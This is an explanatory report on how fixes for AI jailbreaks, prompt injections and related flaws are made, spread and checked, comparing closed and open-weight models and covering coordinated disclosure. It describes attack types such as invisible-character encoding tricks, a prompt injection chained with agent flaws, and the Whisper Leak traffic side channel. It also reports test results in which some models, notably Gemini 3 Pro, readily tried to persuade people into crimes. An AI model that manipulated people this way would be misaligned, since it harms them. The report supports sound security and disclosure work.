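A fix to a closed model reaches every user at once, sometimes within a day, while a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it. But many fixes to closed models are partial, a later release can undo them, and outsiders often can't tell whether the company made one.

### How a repair reaches users

When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, blocks it and tests again. The time this takes depends on which part of the system needs to change. The written instructions that accompany every conversation are the quickest to change. OpenAI puts its rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation in these instructions, partly so that it can update them quickly. Retraining a filter takes longer, although Anthropic had a new one ready within three weeks of Fable 5's suspension. Changing the model itself often has to wait for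 the next release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly strengthened the filters and other safeguards around the model. It put more work into the model's own refusals when it built the next model, GPT-6 Astra.

Flaws in ordinary software can be much quicker to fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses a computer for the user. CAISI's testers thought at first that attackers couldn't use the flaws, but then combined them with a prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

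The side effects of a central repair also reach all customers at once. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that this can interfere with harmless work. The company lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

With an open-weight model, each person or company running a copy has to do part of the work:

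| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make a repair | The developer | The developer or anyone with a copy |
| How it reaches users | The developer changes its servers | Each operator installs the new version |
| Customised versions | The developer can update or withdraw them | Their owners must repeat the customisation on the new weights |
| If the repair causes problems | The developer can restore the old version for everyone | Each operator can go back to the old version |
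| What happens to the flawed version | The developer can switch it off | Downloaded copies keep working |

Old copies matter more for some flaws than others. Suppose 1,000 companies run email assistants on an open-weight model that is vulnerable to prompt injection. The companies are the potential victims, so they have a reason to update. If half of those still running the old version switch each month, about 16 will still be running it after six months.

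Jailbreaks are different because the person running the model may want the harmful answer. That person will keep the old copy even if everyone else updates. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so safeguards against this kind of misuse have to work before release.

Keeping old copies also has advantages. A hospital that has tested one version of an open-weight model can keep using that version. Customers of a closed model may suddenly get a worse version, as GPT-4o users did in April 2025.

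### The encoding attacks that most AI vendors left alone

In 2021 the Cambridge researchers Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, whose symmetry argument appeared earlier, reported two similar flaws to two different industries. The first let an attacker use invisible or look-alike characters to write text that an AI language system would read differently from a person. For example, a filter for abusive language might miss an insult that any human reader would see. The second flaw used the same sort of trick to hide malicious instructions in source code.

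The researchers reported their findings to four suppliers of language systems and 19 suppliers of programming tools. According to their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, most of the affected programming teams took action, though some needed prodding. Of the four language suppliers, only Google had acted by the time the researchers gave a talk on the subject in 2022. Microsoft later started working on a fix.

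The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the difference. Data scientists may have a different attitude to security from programmers, journalists showed less interest in attacks on AI, and rebuilding and testing a large model is slow and expensive. The last reason can't be the whole explanation, because a supplier could in principle clean up suspicious characters before the text reached the model. Four suppliers are too few to support broad conclusions about the industry, and this happened before ChatGPT existed.

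By 2025 at least some companies were responding much faster. OpenAI and AISI met roughly once a week between May and August to discuss flaws in OpenAI's biology safeguards. But OpenAI had invited AISI to test its systems, so someone who sends an unsolicited report may get a slower answer.

### The persuasion test and its retest

In August 2025, FAR.AI published a test of whether models will try to talk people into things, from believing that cake is better than pie to joining a terrorist group. Leading models nearly always refused to help a user commit a crime, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit one.

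FAR.AI gave its results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that newer versions of all three companies' models made such attempts far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI says this disclosure and its own testing of GPT-5 led OpenAI and Google to make fixes.

The improvement at Google didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in February 2026. On clearly harmful topics, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried almost every time, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers didn't need a jailbreak. When they removed two sentences from the prompt, one of which described the exercise as research, Gemini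 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time. Google's safety report had also found it more inclined to manipulate people than earlier models.

It is hard to know how much of the earlier improvement FAR.AI's report caused. Kowal and colleagues found that the rate rose and fell sharply between versions of Gemini Pro over the past year, with no overall trend, so a drop after a report could be a deliberate fix or just another swing. A comparison group would help. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), a study of ordinary IT, had one and found that organisations that got a private report fixed their serious flaws at the same rate as those that didn't.

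The retest covered only closed models. The closest equivalent for open-weight models is the MATS jailbreak described earlier. Kimi's newer version resisted it much better than its older one, but DeepSeek's newer version showed no such improvement.

### Why fixes miss things or disappear

Companies usually fix a jailbreak by training the model or a filter on examples of it. The fix works well on prompts similar to the examples but less well when the same trick appears in an unfamiliar form. This is probably why AISI expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 even after OpenAI's fixes.

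According to a CERT/CC notice by Cullen, last updated on 30 January 2025, OpenAI had fixed a ChatGPT jailbreak reported by the researcher Dave Kuszmar. Five weeks later, CERT/CC was contacting OpenAI about another of his jailbreaks.

Repeated repairs can still make attacks much harder. Towards the end of AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many of the company's alarms. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI's testers, but an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing one.

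Fixes made to one model may not carry over to the next. Two of the GPT-5.6 models have filters that check for suspicious patterns in the model's internal calculations. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train the filters separately for each one. Refusal training can also change from one release to the next, as Gemini's results suggest.

OpenAI publishes some scores that show such changes. The table shows how often each model avoided a bad answer in deliberately difficult tests, run without the filters that protect ordinary users. The prompt injection scores come from the web version of OpenAI's system card.

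| Model | Hate | Extremism | Gore | Prompt injection through search and other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8% | 100% | 80.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 100% | 87.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 100% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92.5% | 80.0% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.2% | 96.2% | 70.8% | 91.0% |

Resistance to prompt injection improved a lot, while the scores for gore got worse. The drop in GPT-5.5's extremism score may be less alarming than it looks, because the percentages would fit a test of just 53 conversations, in which the model would have given four bad answers and its predecessor none.

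### Checking a fix from outside

Retrying the attack is the obvious way to check a fix, but a few failures may prove very little. If a jailbreak used to work half the time, five failures in a row would be strong evidence that something had changed, since they would otherwise happen only 3% of the time. If it used to work 8% of the time, five failures in a row would happen 66% of the time with no fix at all. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 36 failures in a row, and someone who sends a closed model 36 harmful requests may have their account suspended.

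Results also depend on how much the model is set to reason before answering. Kowal and colleagues got harmful persuasion from Gemini 3 Pro about 90% of the time when it was set to reason only a little, and about 25% of the time when it was set to reason more. The second figure is below the 35% they report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so someone who tested only the high setting might have concluded that Google had improved its model.

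Even testers with special access can't always check whether a flaw has been fixed. After AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. But the version OpenAI gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI did better with GPT-5.6, which AISI tested over several rounds.

Companies could make this easier by giving each version of a model a dated name and keeping it available for a while. Kowal and colleagues could compare versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because Google had released them separately, though some are no longer available. Dated names wouldn't be enough, because a company can change the filters around a model without changing the model itself.

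A public change log could give the date a jailbreak was fixed and the general type of attack without revealing the prompt. Outsiders would then at least know when to test again. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists updates to its models, including one to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, and the GPT-5.6 system card has its own change log.

Companies could also publish regression tests, which check whether old flaws have come back. OpenAI's table is a step towards this, but it uses recent versions of the older models, whose scores may differ from those at launch. OpenAI also warns against comparing most scores between system cards, because its tests and graders change. Readers can therefore compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5, but they can't tell whether GPT-5.5 has got better or worse since its release.

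FAR.AI published the code for its persuasion test, so anyone can repeat it, but a company could also train its models to pass it. An independent tester could keep some questions private and publish only the scores. This would be especially useful for checking claims based on testing that the company ran or arranged, such as OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

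Fixes to open-weight models are much easier to check. Anyone can run the old and new versions side by side, with the same settings and as many attempts as their computing resources allow. Attackers can do this too, and may learn from the differences what the developer was trying to fix.

### When several vendors have the same flaw

When several companies' products share a flaw, fixing one doesn't fix the others, and publishing the flaw can expose them all. Companies can also get different amounts of warning. CERT/CC told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, 50 days before it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the notice discussed earlier. Meta had 38 days' warning, and X, which ran Grok, had 17.

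CERT/CC's notice doesn't show which vendors blocked the jailbreaks. CERT/CC had no statement from six of the seven companies it lists and recorded their status as "unknown". Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected products, but the notice has no entry for Microsoft.

A flaw called Whisper Leak affected even more services. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but not the size and timing of each piece. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that an internet provider or a government watching this traffic could often work out a conversation's topic. They tested 28 models by trying to detect conversations asking whether money laundering is legal. For 17 of the models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could pick out 5% to 20% of these conversations without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about this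 topic.

Whisper Leak has little to do with whether the weights are public. DeepSeek's R1 is open-weight, and it leaked information through both DeepSeek's service and Microsoft's. Each company has to fix the service it runs. People who run R1 entirely on their own computers don't have the problem, because their answers never cross the internet.

After McDonald and Bar Or reported the flaw, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced protections, while some other providers declined to act or didn't reply. The researchers tested three kinds of protection, including adding random padding to each piece. All three made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

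Researchers who find a flaw shared by several vendors have to decide how long to wait before publishing it. If eight vendors each have an independent 90% chance of fixing the flaw within 90 days, there is only a 43% chance that all eight will. Waiting for the slowest vendor leaves every vendor's customers uninformed, but publishing at 90 days exposes the customers of any vendor that hasn't finished its fix. A fix can also reveal the flaw. Someone who noticed that one company had started padding its messages might guess why and try the attack on its competitors.

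Notifying everyone affected is also a lot of work. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) describes vendors that wanted reports by web form, through a bounty platform or by email, and many open-source projects that could not handle a report confidentially. It also warns that the incentives of company bug bounties can conflict with coordinated disclosure to many vendors. For example, a researcher may have to keep quiet to get paid by one company when the others need to know about the flaw.

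A flaw in one model can affect many products that use it. Piao and colleagues point out that the company selling an application may not control the model that contains the flaw. The developer of a closed model can repair it for all these applications at once. With an open-weight model, each application's vendor has to install the new version, and customers may not know which model the application uses or whether the vendor has updated it.
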